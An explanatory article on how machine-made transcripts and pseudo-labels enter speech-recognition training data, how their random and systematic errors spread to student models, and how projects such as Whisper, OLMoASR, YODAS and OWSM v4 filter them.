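# Machine-Made Transcripts and Labels in AI Training Data: How Their Errors Spread and How They Are Detected

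## How machine-made labels enter training data

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turns recorded speech into text. An ASR system, or recogniser, learns from audio paired with transcripts of what the speaker said. The transcript is the label, the answer that the recogniser should learn to give. At first people wrote these transcripts, but other recognisers wrote most of those in the largest speech corpora of the 2020s, and language models now punctuate, correct and translate them. Training treats these machine-made transcripts as correct, so one system's errors can pass into the next.

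### Learning from audio and text

Many current recognisers write a transcript one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the audio x and the tokens it has already written. The probability of a whole transcript y is the product of these steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, x)

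Alibaba's *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula of this form for one of the newest recognisers, with the user's instructions as a further input. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the label's tokens. The loss compares the model's output only with the label, so training moves the model towards a wrong transcript in the same way as towards a right one.

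The usual measure of a transcript's quality is the word error rate (WER). A program lines the transcript up with a reference, normally one that a person wrote or corrected, and counts the substituted words (S), the deleted words (D) and the inserted words (I). With N words in the reference,

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a speaker says "she left the keys on the table" and the recogniser outputs "and she left the cheese on table". The word "and" is an insertion, "cheese" for "keys" is a substitution, and the missing second "the" is a deletion. Dividing these three errors by the seven words spoken gives a word error rate (WER) of 43%. The character error rate (CER) is the same calculation using characters instead of words, which suits languages such as Japanese that do not put spaces between words.

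WER gives every error the same weight. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) illustrates this with the sentence "I was at home". The transcripts "I was home" and "I was not at home" both score 25%, though only the second reverses the meaning. WER also doesn't distinguish repeated errors from varied ones, a difference that matters a great deal for training data. A recogniser that writes "cheese" for "keys" every time can have the same WER as one that makes a different mistake each time.

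### The cost of human transcripts

Professional transcription of English in the United States takes three to six hours of work and costs $90 to $180 per hour of audio, according to Diarra, Coulibaly and Leventhal (2025), in *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages*. At those rates, a corpus of a million hours would take three to six million hours of labour and cost $90 million to $180 million. Careful work takes even longer. Transcribers in *English Broadcast News Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Thomas, Suzuki and colleagues, 2019) needed 14 to 16 hours per hour of news, and a senior colleague spent another three checking the result. Transcription is hardest in languages with few practised writers. Diarra and colleagues found that just correcting a recogniser's draft in Bambara, a language of Mali, took 30 to 36 hours per hour of audio.

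Crowd work is far cheaper. In *Cheap, Fast and Good Enough* (2010), Novotney and Callison-Burch paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk $5 to transcribe each hour of English telephone speech. But their 1,089 workers together transcribed about ten hours of speech a day, and at that pace a million hours would take some 270 years. The smaller of the two recognisers in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) processes 2,000 seconds of audio per second, so it could transcribe a million hours in about three weeks.

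### Routes into a corpus

The most open route is deliberate pseudo-labelling, in which a model produces labels, called pseudo-labels, that training then treats as correct. The model that produces them is the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. In *Distil-Whisper* (2023), for example, OpenAI's recogniser Whisper was the teacher and labelled 21,170 hours of speech. Commercial systems use far more. The *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* reports about 40 million pseudo-labelled hours for one stage of training, and the later Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR learned from the output of several recognisers, including Whisper. *Anatomy of Industrial Scale Multilingual ASR* (2024), from the company AssemblyAI, describes 1.62 million pseudo-labelled hours alongside 188,000 hours with reference transcripts. AssemblyAI's engineers ran two recognisers over the audio and discarded any sample where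 the WER between the two outputs was more than 20%. A rule like this, which decides what stays in the training set, is called a filter.

Developers can also use labels that already exist on the web. This is a form of weak supervision, which means training on labels that were found or generated with little effort and not checked individually. Some of these labels are marked as machine-made, such as YouTube's automatic captions, but many are not. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports that many of the transcripts collected with web audio to train Whisper were the output of existing speech recognisers.

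Subtitles that people upload to YouTube may also come from captioning software. YouTube separates them from its own automatic captions, and corpus builders often take them for human work. *An Exploration of Captioning Practices and Challenges of Individual Content Creators* (2022) describes tools that caption a video without any human intervention. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes two filters used to build a French and multilingual corpus. The first excluded every subtitle file that YouTube marked as automatic. The second kept only files containing capitals, lower-case letters and punctuation, to remove unmarked recogniser output. Uploaded subtitles from software that adds capitals and punctuation would pass both filters. Biswas, Boumadane and colleagues judged in *An efficient approach for the automated segmentation and transcription* that pre-trained recognisers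 had often produced the transcripts in People's Speech, a corpus of some 30,000 hours that relied on existing subtitles.

The last route is rewriting, in which a model changes a label written by a person or another system. In *ReHear* (2026), an audio language model, which takes sound as well as text, refines pseudo-labels over repeated rounds. Biswas and colleagues used a longer chain to replace the People's Speech transcripts. One recogniser transcribed the recordings, a second model restored the punctuation, a third aligned the resulting sentences with the audio, and another recogniser transcribed each segment again. An error in the final text may come from more than one of these steps. To trace it, a user of the corpus needs the label's provenance, which is a record of who or what produced the label, which model was used, and any later edits.

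### Random and systematic error

The harm done by wrong labels depends largely on whether the errors are consistent with one another. Random errors vary from one label to the next, while systematic errors are those the labelling model repeats in the same circumstances.

This follows from the training objective. Suppose the model cannot tell apart 100 recordings of the word "keys", and nₖ of them carry label k. If the model gives label k the probability qₖ, the log-likelihood of all the labels is the sum of nₖ log qₖ. Because the probabilities must add up to one, this sum is largest when qₖ = nₖ / 100. A model that fits its data well therefore gives each label a probability that matches its share of the recordings, and it normally writes the most probable label when it transcribes.

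Suppose that 70 of the recordings carry the label "keys" and the other 30 carry 30 different wrong words. The model gives "keys" a probability of 0.70 and each wrong word 0.01, so its best guess is right. If instead 60 recordings carry "cheese" and 40 carry "keys", the model gives "cheese" 0.60 and learns the wrong word. This happens because the errors are all the same word as well as numerous. If the 60 errors had been 60 different words, "keys" would still have won by 0.40 to 0.01. More data from the same teacher does not help, since 10,000 recordings with the same proportions lead to the same answer.

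A student can learn a systematic error that affects only a minority of a word's recordings. If 15 of the 100 speakers share an accent and the teacher writes "cheese" for all 15, the labels are 85% correct, but a student that can detect the accent in the audio will still learn "cheese" for those speakers. Real recognisers also make patterned errors. Harrington and colleagues studied thirteen speakers with non-standard British accents and found that most of the substituted words sounded similar to what the speaker had said.

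The counting argument is a simplification, because a real model shares what it learns across words and uses the surrounding sentence, but experiments with damaged transcripts broadly agree with it. For *Effects of Transcription Errors on Supervised Learning in Speech Recognition* (2003), Sundaram mislabelled 16% of the training data by hand. Performance fell by only 8.5% relative to the baseline on telephone conversations and by 12% on strings of letters and digits. Sundaram attributed this to the statistical models of the time, which clustered around the correct majority, so the outliers contributed little. Novotney and Callison-Burch found much the same with human errors. Their crowd transcripts disagreed with professional ones on 23% of words, yet a recogniser trained on them had a WER of 42.0%, against 39.5% with the professional transcripts. Some of that disagreement was harmless spelling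 variation, so the true error rate of the labels was below 23%.

Bataev (2025), in *RNN-Transducer-based Losses for Speech Recognition on Noisy Targets*, put random word errors into the transcripts of LibriSpeech, a standard corpus of audiobook recordings. Corrupting 20% of the words raised the word error rate (WER) by 2.9 to 3.5 points. When half of the words were deleted, training collapsed and WER reached 81.4%, compared with a baseline of 6.8%. The deletions were at random positions, but they all trained the model towards the same wrong answer, which was to write nothing. At 50%, that answer is as common as the right word, which is where the counting argument predicts trouble. The type of recogniser also matters, because Bataev's design feeds the transcript's earlier words back into the model during training, so an error can also disturb what the model learns about later words.

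Evidence that student models copy patterned errors is easy to find in extreme cases. *From Weak Labels to Strong Results* (2025) describes a model trained on transcripts in which sound-alikes or common misspellings replaced the original words. For "Everybody talks about happiness these days", the model wrote "e bod tal abou hapne thel da", which keeps traces of the sounds but almost none of the spelling. The word error rate (WER) is 117%, because the output has seven wrong words and the reference has only six. After further training on ten minutes of accurate data, the model wrote "Ever body talks about hapines thees das".

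A model trained on machine-made labels can also become more accurate than the program that produced them. The *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* describes a model that learned to mark when each word begins and ends from the output of an older program, the Montreal Forced Aligner. The Qwen Team acknowledges that these labels contain both noise and systematic shifts, and reports that its model smooths them out and produces timings 67% to 77% closer to human ones than other alignment methods do. Averaging over many examples would explain how the model removed the noise, but it should not remove a shift common to all the labels. Some of the shifts must therefore have varied from one context to another, or another part of the model's training helped correct them.

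### History: from closed captions to web-scale corpora

Training on imperfect transcripts began with television, well before web-scale corpora. In 1997 Witbrock and Hauptmann, in *Improving Acoustic Models by Watching Television*, used the closed captions of American news broadcasts. About 16% of the caption words were wrong, and their recogniser had a word error rate (WER) of 62.2%, whereas the best systems on the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking, now reach about 4.4%. They reasoned that captioners and the recogniser made largely independent errors, so a run of three or more matching words was probably correct. Only 4.5% of the spoken words passed this test, but training on them lowered the WER to 59.5%. Witbrock and Hauptmann noted the method's weakness, which is that it selects speech the recogniser can already handle.

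Soon afterwards, in *Unsupervised Training of a Speech Recognizer Using TV Broadcasts*, Kemp and Waibel trained a recogniser on German news without using captions. When they adapted it to its own unfiltered output, its word error rate (WER) rose by 1.8 points. When they kept only the words recognised with reasonable confidence and also enlarged the model, the WER fell from 32.2% to 30.4%. In a separate test, machine transcripts filtered this way gave about a third of the improvement that human transcripts of the same broadcasts gave.

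In the 2000s researchers returned to using captions, now as "light supervision", a term that Lamel, Gauvain and Adda (2001), in *Investigating lightly supervised acoustic model training*, used for training with less manual transcription. Nguyen and Xiang (2004), in *Light supervision in acoustic model training*, kept 702 hours of news on which captions and recogniser agreed, and cut the WER by a relative 13%. Chan and Woodland (2004), in *Improving broadcast news transcription by lightly supervised discriminative training*, used the captions only to bias a recogniser towards the likely words, then trained on the recogniser's text, so the labels were machine-made.

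The next source was YouTube, which has offered automatic captions since 2009. *Mining YouTube* (2019) searched for cooking videos and found 30,557 with automatic captions and 5,842 with manual ones. In *KT-Speech-Crawler*, Lakomkin, Magg and colleagues (2019) preferred captions that users had uploaded. They compared three phrases from each video with the output of Google's recogniser and dropped the video if the similarity was below 70%. This test removes captions that are in the wrong language or out of sync with the audio, but machine-written captions would tend to pass it. *End-to-end ASR* (2019) showed that models trained only on pseudo-labels, in this case machine transcripts of LibriVox audiobooks, outperformed models trained on the human-written text of LibriSpeech.

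Whisper, released in 2022, was trained on 680,000 hours of web audio. Chen, Takamichi and colleagues (2026) have since released 1.1 million hours of audio from YouTube in *YODAS v3*. Uploaded subtitles make up 3.7% of the data, down from 20% in the previous version. Chen and colleagues suspect that fewer people write their own subtitles because automatic captions have become good enough.

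## Whisper and OLMoASR: filtering machine-made transcripts out of web audio

Before training Whisper, OpenAI tried to remove machine-made transcripts from the web audio it had collected. It described its filtering rules but did not publish the data. In *OLMoASR*, Ngo, Deitke and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the process openly and measured how much several of the rules improve a speech recogniser.

### Whisper's cleaning rules

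Many speech recognition projects standardise their transcripts before training. Radford and colleagues mostly left the text as they found it, so that Whisper would learn to write capitals, punctuation and numbers directly. This meant Whisper would also learn the style of any captioning software whose transcripts were in the data.

That style also made machine transcripts easier to find. Commas, question marks and paragraph breaks are hard to infer from sound, and many recognisers of the time left them out. Radford and colleagues considered a transcript written entirely in capitals or entirely in lower case very unlikely to be human work. Some recognisers added formatting afterwards with simple rules, but their output often had other signs of machine origin, such as having no commas at all.

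The next check compared the language of the audio with that of the transcript. One model identified the spoken language, and a program called CLD2 identified the language of the transcript. If the two differed, the pair was excluded from the speech recognition data. If the transcript in such a pair was in English, it was probably a translation, so the pair was used to train Whisper's second task, translating speech into English.

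The exception also produced wrong labels. Welsh appeared to have 9,000 hours of translation data, more than French, Spanish or Russian. The developers found that most of it was English-captioned English speech that the language-identification model had mistaken for Welsh. Whisper's translations from Welsh scored only 13 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation, far below what 9,000 hours of real translation data should have produced.

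The developers also removed transcripts that were nearly identical to others, partly to reduce automatically generated content. They don't describe their method, but Ngo and colleagues used a common technique called MinHash for the same purpose. It breaks each transcript into overlapping runs of five tokens and estimates the similarity s of two transcripts, meaning the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in both. A hash function turns each transcript into a number in such a way that two transcripts get the same number with probability s. With 112 hash functions in 14 groups of eight, the program marks two transcripts as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one group:

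p(marked as duplicates) = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

This probability is 5% for transcripts with a similarity of 0.5, 77% at 0.75 and more than 99.9% at 0.9. The step removed 505,000 of 17 million transcripts, or 3%, in OLMoASR.

Whisper's developers did their last round of cleaning after training an initial model. They calculated the model's error rate on each data source, then inspected the sources by hand, giving priority to large ones with high error rates. They found many transcripts that covered only part of the speech or were out of sync with it, as well as low-quality machine captions that the earlier rules had missed.

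This kind of inspection finds machine transcripts that differ from the model's output. A website with captions from a good speech recogniser would have had a low error rate, so the developers would have had little reason to look at it.

OpenAI published neither the training data nor the filter's own error rate, which leaves the amount of machine-made text in Whisper's data unknown. It depends on three quantities: the share m of transcripts that were machine-made at the start, the fraction a of these that the filter missed, and the fraction b of human transcripts that it wrongly removed. The share of machine-made transcripts after filtering is

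m × a / (m × a + (1 − m) × (1 − b))

Suppose half of the transcripts are machine-made and the filter removes no human-written ones. If it misses a fifth of the machine-made transcripts, they make up 17% of the filtered data, rising to 44% if it misses four fifths.

### The fear of "transcript-ese"

Radford and colleagues wanted to keep Whisper from learning "transcript-ese". The word is modelled on "translationese", which means the features, such as a lack of variety, that distinguish translated text from text first written in the same language.

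Early versions of Whisper added plausible but almost always wrong speaker names to their transcripts. They did this because many training transcripts included speaker names, which a model can rarely work out from 30 seconds of audio. Brief further training on transcripts without speaker names removed the behavior.

The Whisper developers cited *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation* (Ghorbani, Firat and colleagues, 2021) as having shown that a mixture of human and machine-generated data can significantly impair translation systems. Ghorbani and colleagues trained English-to-German translation models on two datasets, each with about 2.2 billion sentence pairs. For one, they had a model translate human-written German into English, so the machine-made text was the input. For the other, they had a model translate human-written English into German, so the machine-made text was the output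 that the new models learned to write. Because every pair in both datasets had one machine-made side, the experiment didn't test a mixture or show how the damage depends on the share of machine text.

When the machine text was the input, larger models fitted the training data better, but above about 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) their results on test data got worse. The model that produced the English had 380 million parameters. Ghorbani and colleagues suspected that its size set the limit, but left this for later work to check. A follow-up paper, *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022), found that replacing ordinary translation pairs with such back-translated text can also significantly reduce the benefit of adding more data.

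Transcripts are the output a speech recogniser learns to produce, so the dataset with machine-translated German is the closer comparison. On that dataset even the smallest models reached a loss of about 0.16, which means they typically gave each correct token a probability of about 85%. They also showed signs of overfitting, or learning the training examples so closely that they do worse on new ones. Ghorbani and colleagues linked this to machine-translated text being simpler and easier to predict than human writing.

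It's unclear how far the translation study's finding applies to speech. A model can learn to choose the blandest of a sentence's many good translations, but a recording has more or less one correct sequence of words, which leaves less room for simplification except in punctuation, capitals and the treatment of hesitations. Machine transcripts also contain wrong words, but that is a different problem from the one in the study.

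Whisper's results provide some indirect evidence. Radford and colleagues worried that larger models might stop improving once they matched the quality of their labels, so they compared models with 39 million to 1.55 billion parameters. Multilingual recognition and translation kept improving with size, but English recognition improved much less at the larger sizes. The developers attributed this to Whisper approaching human accuracy in English. Bad labels could produce the same pattern, but in a test on 25 recordings, entirely human transcription services had a word error rate (WER) only a fraction of a percentage point below Whisper's, which supports the developers' explanation.

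### OLMoASR's filtering experiments

Ngo and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Washington, started with three million hours of English audio and its transcripts from the public internet. About 2.4 million hours remained after they split the recordings into segments, and about two million after a language check similar to Whisper's. They used these two million hours as their baseline because the language check does not assess transcript quality.

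They then applied different filters to the baseline and trained a model on each result. Each model had 39 million parameters and the same design as the smallest Whisper. One filter counted upper-case and lower-case lines to find transcripts written mostly in a single case. Another checked for lines identical to the line before. The last measured the WER between the uploaded text and a machine transcript of the same recording, and removed whole transcripts above 50% and single segments above 70%.

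The table gives the average WER on 14 benchmarks of short recordings.

| Text removed | Hours kept | Share of baseline | Average WER | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,010,447 | 100% | 37.2% | |
| Single-case text | 1,367,506 | 68.0% | 32.4% | −4.8 |
| Repeated lines | 1,207,676 | 60.1% | 22.7% | −14.5 |
| Repeated lines and upper-case text | 1,139,722 | 56.7% | 21.9% | −15.3 |
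| Repeated lines and all single-case text | 944,106 | 47.0% | 22.6% | −14.6 |
| Text that differs from a machine transcript | 908,923 | 45.2% | 20.7% | −16.5 |

Each row starts again from the baseline, so the 20.7% in the last row reflects the comparison filter alone.

The Whisper developers reasoned that transcripts entirely in lower case are almost certainly machine-made. But when Ngo and colleagues removed transcripts that were mostly lower case, in addition to repeated lines and upper-case text, the word error rate rose from 21.9% to 22.6%, and they kept the lower-case text. The difference is small, and they report only one result for each filter, with no estimate of the variation between training runs. Still, the result gives no sign that the lower-case transcripts did any harm.

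Removing the lower-case transcripts also reduced the remaining hours by 17%, but this reduction probably had little effect. In a separate test with a 74-million-parameter model, the WER fell by only 2.1 points when Ngo and colleagues increased the data from about 50,000 hours to a million. Perhaps the lower-case transcripts covered kinds of speech that were rare in the rest of the data.

These scores also don't reflect some forms of transcript-ese. Ngo and colleagues used Whisper's evaluation method, which standardises the model's output and the reference before counting errors. A model that had learned to write without capitals or commas would have the same WER as one that used them correctly. The experiments therefore measure whether the filters improve word accuracy, but not whether they improve style, such as capitalisation and punctuation.

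The finished training set contained about a million hours. Trained on it, the smallest OLMoASR model had an average WER of 20.5%, against 20.1% for the equivalent Whisper model. A version with 769 million parameters reached 12.8%, against Whisper's 12.4%. So public data and fairly simple filters were enough to come close to Whisper's accuracy. But the 20.5% is close to the 20.7% from the comparison filter alone, which suggests that the style rules add little to that filter.

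### Why the filters helped

The table does not show how much removing machine transcripts alone lowers the WER, because the filters removed several kinds of bad text at once. The largest drop, 16.5 percentage points, came from the comparison filter, which Ai2 describes as aimed at transcripts that are unfaithful to the audio or poorly aligned with it. Ai2 describes the upper-case and repeated-line filters as aimed at noisy machine-generated transcripts.

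Removing repeated lines accounts for most of the gain from the filters that targeted machine text. But a repeated line is a bad label whether a person or a machine wrote it. If the speaker said a sentence once and the transcript contains it twice, training moves the model towards writing it twice. Ngo and colleagues point out that repetition can also misalign the text with the audio.

Checking letter case comes closer to testing whether a person or a machine wrote a transcript, because case is not directly related to whether the words are right. Removing single-case text lowered the WER by 4.8 points when it was the only filter. After repeated lines were removed, it lowered the WER by 0.1 points, from 22.7% to 22.6%. This suggests that the case filter helped mainly because many single-case transcripts also contained repeated lines.

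Misaligned transcripts can do serious damage even when they aren't machine-made. *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* (2026) describes an early version of its model that trained on a pool with about 40,000 segments whose transcripts didn't match the audio closely enough. The model began to hallucinate, writing fluent text that corresponded to nothing in the recording. Its developers added two checks, one for an implausible number of words per minute and one for how well the text could be aligned with the sound. They report no hallucinations in their evaluations since then.

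To separate these effects, researchers would need human and machine transcripts of known origin, with similar alignment and similar amounts of audio. When filtering data for OLMoASR, Ngo and colleagues inferred the transcripts' origin from the text, and they did not measure how often they were right.

The comparison filter is also limited by its use of a machine transcript as the standard. Ngo and colleagues accept that automatic transcripts are less precise than manual ones, but consider them reliable enough for detecting bad text. However, an uploaded caption from a similar recogniser would contain similar mistakes and match the standard almost perfectly, so the filter would keep it.

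The filter could increase the share of machine-made text. Suppose half of the transcripts are machine-made, and the filter keeps 95% of these but only 80% of the human-written ones. The machine-made share then rises from 50% to 54%.

Good human transcripts can fail the comparison for two reasons. First, people often shorten what they hear. In *Refining Transcripts With TV Subtitles by Prompt-Based Weakly Supervised Training of ASR* (2025), the subtitles of Flemish television programmes had a WER of 34.3% against exact transcripts of the speech. Most such subtitles would probably pass a 50% threshold, but a stricter filter would remove them. Second, the recogniser may be wrong. If it misrecognises 55% of the words of a speaker with a strong accent, a perfect human transcript of that speaker will fail, even though a new model could learn a great deal from such recordings. Witbrock and Hauptmann's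 1997 caption filter had the same weakness.

Removing text that differs from a recogniser's output can still be useful. In *Leveraging Broadcast Media Subtitle Transcripts for Automatic Speech Recognition and Subtitling* (2025), strict filtering of this kind improved a model that treated subtitles as exact transcripts. A model that learned subtitles and exact transcripts as two separate kinds of output did not need this filtering. The Flemish project gave its model the subtitles as hints, not as the correct answer. Both methods use subtitles without treating every word as correct.

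### Captions that pass the style rules

Style rules work only while captioning software writes differently from people. The punctuation and letter-case filter in *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* removed 6,446 of 51,934 videos (12%) when applied to French YouTube subtitles collected at the end of 2022. A later check compared the first 30 seconds of each video with a recogniser's output and removed 18% of the remaining videos.

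Some automatic captions still lack punctuation, which is why *The TUB Sign Language Corpus Collection* (2025) gives no sentence count for a video platform's automatic subtitles. But Whisper learned from text with capitals and punctuation, so its output can pass the style rules that OpenAI used to build Whisper's training data. OpenAI later used transcripts from one version of Whisper to train the next, Whisper large-v3.

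People are also poor at identifying machine transcripts. In an experiment from *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017), technically experienced participants saw a human and a machine transcript of the same utterance, along with a reference transcript. The researchers had standardised the text, which removed most formatting clues. The participants picked out the human transcript in 188 of 353 trials, or 53%. Guessing would do at least this well about one time in eight. Recognisers have improved greatly since 2017, so the task is probably harder now.

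Credits in subtitle files are another clue to a transcript's origin. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) used them to identify who had supplied its subtitles. A single professional company supplied 49% of the clips, 25% came from official records of parliamentary debates, and 11% came from broadcaster subtitles with no credit. A credit names the supplier, but the supplier may still have corrected a speech recogniser's draft. Corpus builders also tend to delete credits. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* reports removing them because Whisper, which was trained on similar subtitles, sometimes writes such credits when the audio is silent. Moving the credits to a separate field would have preserved this evidence of where the subtitles came from.

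Whisper's hallucinations might also help identify machine-made captions. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) lists 40,891 stock phrases, many of which Whisper writes when nobody has said them. Searching for these phrases would only find captions that contain such hallucinations, and people also say some of them in videos, such as "thank you for watching". No detector published in 2025 or 2026 appears to be designed for machine captions with good punctuation.

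Recent projects tend to check whether a subtitle is accurate, without trying to find out who wrote it. Teke (2026) did this for a small Turkish recogniser in *ufakzeka-kulak*, excluding YouTube's automatic captions and transcribing all the YouTube audio with a newer version of Whisper. An uploaded subtitle became the label if its WER against Whisper's transcript was no more than 20%. Otherwise Whisper's transcript became the label, if a second recogniser agreed with it closely. The selected YouTube data consisted of 370 hours with uploaded subtitles and 4,327 hours with machine transcripts. A subtitle written with Whisper would very probably have passed the test and counted among the 370 hours.

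Teke had chosen the agreement threshold using 3,428 clips with human transcripts. Whisper's WER was 16.3% on all the clips and 12.5% on those where the second recogniser agreed. Part of the remaining error comes from the way the human transcripts divide words, but filtering by agreement clearly left some mistakes in the labels. The finished model had a WER of 9.2% on a standard Turkish test, compared with 6.0% for Whisper large-v3, which is many times larger.

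## YODAS: training on YouTube's automatic captions

Ngo and colleagues had to infer from the text which of their transcripts were machine-made. YouTube gives a more direct indication because it stores user-uploaded subtitles separately from its automatic captions. In *YODAS*, Li, Takamichi and colleagues (2024) kept the two apart in a very large corpus, then trained the same speech recognition model on each kind.

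The corpus contains more than 500,000 hours of speech in over 100 languages, all from videos with a Creative Commons licence. About 86,000 hours have uploaded subtitles, which Li and colleagues call manual, and 336,000 hours have automatic captions. The rest has no text. YouTube's speech recogniser therefore produced the text for about 80% of the labelled hours.

### Manual and automatic captions

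Manual and automatic captions divide speech differently. *Mining YouTube*, the 2019 cooking-video project, found that people usually write one or two captions per sentence, so the captions line up with where sentences begin and end. Automatic captions had no punctuation and covered fixed stretches of speech, usually five to seven seconds long, so a break could fall in the middle of a phrase. In Li and colleagues' English sample, 100,000 manual utterances totaled 160 hours, an average of 5.8 seconds each.

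Corpus builders have long distrusted the timing of YouTube captions. *MERLOT Reserve*, a 2022 project on learning from video, found that automatic captions appear about 0.1 seconds before each word and don't show where a pause begins. *SlideSpeech* (2023) used the text of YouTube subtitles but ignored the timestamps. Lakomkin and colleagues found that wrong timings could cut off the first or last word of a clip. When their alignment program could not find that word in the audio, they extended the clip by up to half a second.

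The "manual" subtitles may also include machine-written text. Li and colleagues describe them as "(possibly) manually generated". Creators can upload the output of captioning software or correct YouTube's draft, and the help page *Automatic captions on long-form videos and Shorts* encourages them to review automatic captions. When a creator fixes three words and publishes the result, a recogniser may have written most of the "manual" subtitle. If human captions are the better labels, such subtitles make the quality gap between the manual and automatic subsets smaller than the gap between human and machine captions.

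Subtitles written by people may also be poor transcripts. For *Loquacious Set*, Parcollet, Tseng and colleagues (2025) built a 25,000-hour English corpus partly from the manual subset of YODAS. They found emojis, scene descriptions and messages to subscribers in the subtitles. They also ran a language-identification model over 16,500 hours labelled as English, and only 9,200 hours (56%) passed. The few rejected samples they listened to were in other languages or unintelligible.

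A later study of this corpus shows that a model can learn an error from very few bad transcripts. In *Supplementary Resources and Analysis for Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Rossenbach, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) found the name "Matheus Aaron" at the start of 74 transcripts in a 2,500-hour training set. They listened to the ten that were also in a smaller set, and nobody says the name in any of them. At the corpus's average clip length, that is about one transcript in 13,000. Yet almost every type of model they trained sometimes put a name in front of an otherwise correct transcript of a YODAS recording, as in "Matheus Aaron would involve". Perhaps something in the audio, such as a particular channel's sound, predicted the name. If so, the name could have appeared in a large share of the transcripts for recordings that sounded alike.

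### The controlled comparison

To compare the subsets, Li and colleagues took 100,000 English utterances from each, applied the same alignment filter and trained the same model on each set. The character error rate (CER) was 14.9% for the model trained on manual subtitles and 32.3% for the one trained on automatic captions. The last column of the table shows the CER minus deletions.

| Training captions | CER | Deletions | Substitutions and insertions |
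|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 14.9% | 7.5 | 7.4 |
| Automatic | 32.3% | 26.6 | 5.7 |

Deletions account for the whole gap. They differ by 19.1 percentage points, while the CERs differ by only 17.4, because the model trained on automatic captions made slightly fewer errors of the other kinds. (The paper's text puts the manual deletions at 7.0, not 7.5, which changes little.)

That model also wrote less, so it had fewer chances to make other errors. It left out 26.6 of every 100 characters, and its 5.7 other errors amount to 7.8% of the remaining 73.4. The same calculation gives 8.0% for the model trained on manual subtitles, so the two models were about equally accurate where they did write something. This comparison is approximate because it counts insertions along with substitutions, and a model that skips the hardest speech will look better on the rest.

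Wrong words in the automatic captions are therefore a poor explanation for the gap. A model that learned "cheese" for "keys" would write "cheese", which counts as a substitution. Some wrong words might lower a model's confidence enough that it writes nothing, but they would be unlikely to cause 19 points of deletions without a visible rise in other errors.

Missing words are a better explanation. YouTube's recogniser may leave out quiet or overlapping speech, and a YouTube setting hides words that might be inappropriate. But if the gaps were random, a great many words would have to be missing, because by the counting argument a model should still write a word that is absent from a quarter of its labels. In Bataev's experiments with audiobooks, training collapsed when half the words were missing, and YouTube's captions seem unlikely to have been that incomplete.

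Bad timing could do the same damage even if the captions had far fewer errors. YouTube normally shows automatic captions as scrolling lines, and one line stays on the screen while the speaker moves on to the next. If a corpus builder cuts the audio to match the time a line is visible, the clip will contain words that its label lacks. Because these words will tend to be at the end of the clip, the model could learn to stop transcribing early. The alignment filter should have removed the worst such clips, but those with a moderate mismatch could pass it.

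Timing is probably the best of the three explanations, though the totals can't confirm it. Deletions mostly at the ends of clips would suggest a timing problem, while deletions spread throughout would suggest missing words. A more direct test would be to realign the automatic captions with the audio and retrain the model.

Large deletions also occur with manual subtitles. Rossenbach and colleagues found that all their models skipped long sections of some YODAS recordings, although these recordings sounded no less intelligible than the others. When they gave one type of model ten times as much training data, its deletions on audiobooks fell from 1.3 to 0.7 percentage points, but its deletions on YODAS went from 6.4 to 6.6. Another type's deletions on YODAS fell from 4.5 to 3.0. The new data came from the same sources as the old, so it would have contained the same kinds of mismatch.

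Ngo and colleagues also trained models on YODAS, using 190,000 hours of English audio with both kinds of caption. At each of the three model sizes they tested, the YODAS model had a higher word error rate (WER) than the model trained on OLMoASR's own filtered data, by up to 2.7 points, even though both processed the same amount of audio in training.

### What an alignment score measures

An alignment score says how well a text fits a stretch of audio. One common way to calculate it uses a recogniser trained with connectionist temporal classification (CTC). This kind of model divides the audio into short steps and at each step gives a probability to every token and to a "blank", which means that no new token starts there. A program then looks for the most probable sequence of tokens and blanks that spells out the given text. If p₁ to p_T are the probabilities along that sequence, a simple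 score is their average logarithm:

score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T) / T

Suppose a clip has 60 steps and the correct text has a probability of 0.95 at each step, which gives a score of −0.05. If the text is missing four of the spoken words, each one token long, the sequence must have a blank at four steps where the model detects a word. If each blank has a probability of 0.01, the score drops to −0.35. If the text is complete but has "cheese" where the speaker said "keys", the model may still give "cheese" a probability of 0.3 because it sounds similar. The score is then −0.07, close to that of the correct text.

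An alignment filter is therefore good at finding captions with missing or badly timed words, but it often misses the sound-alike errors that recognisers tend to make. Its score also doesn't show whether a person or a machine wrote a caption. A fluent machine transcript that follows the audio closely will score better than a person's tidy summary.

Li and colleagues set the cut-off directly on the score, trying values of 16, 2 and 1. But the same score can mean different things in different languages, because the acoustic model works better in some than in others. A later project replaced the fixed cut-off with a ranking within each language.

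### How OWSM v4 cleaned the corpus

The Open Whisper-style Speech Models (OWSM) project builds speech recognisers like Whisper from public data. In *OWSM v4*, Peng, Shakeel and colleagues (2025) set out to add YODAS to the project's training data. They started with a release containing about 370,000 hours of uncut recordings and their captions. After discarding YouTube's timings, they used an earlier OWSM model to realign the text with the audio. They then cut the recordings into utterances of at most 30 seconds and removed those with only music or other non-speech sounds, which left 345,000 hours.

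Next they identified each utterance's language from the audio and again from the text, and kept the utterance only if both results matched its label. This left 284,000 hours in 75 languages. Finally, they ranked the utterances in each language by alignment score and marked the lowest-scoring fraction, θ, as bad. They dropped any longer passage that contained a bad utterance.

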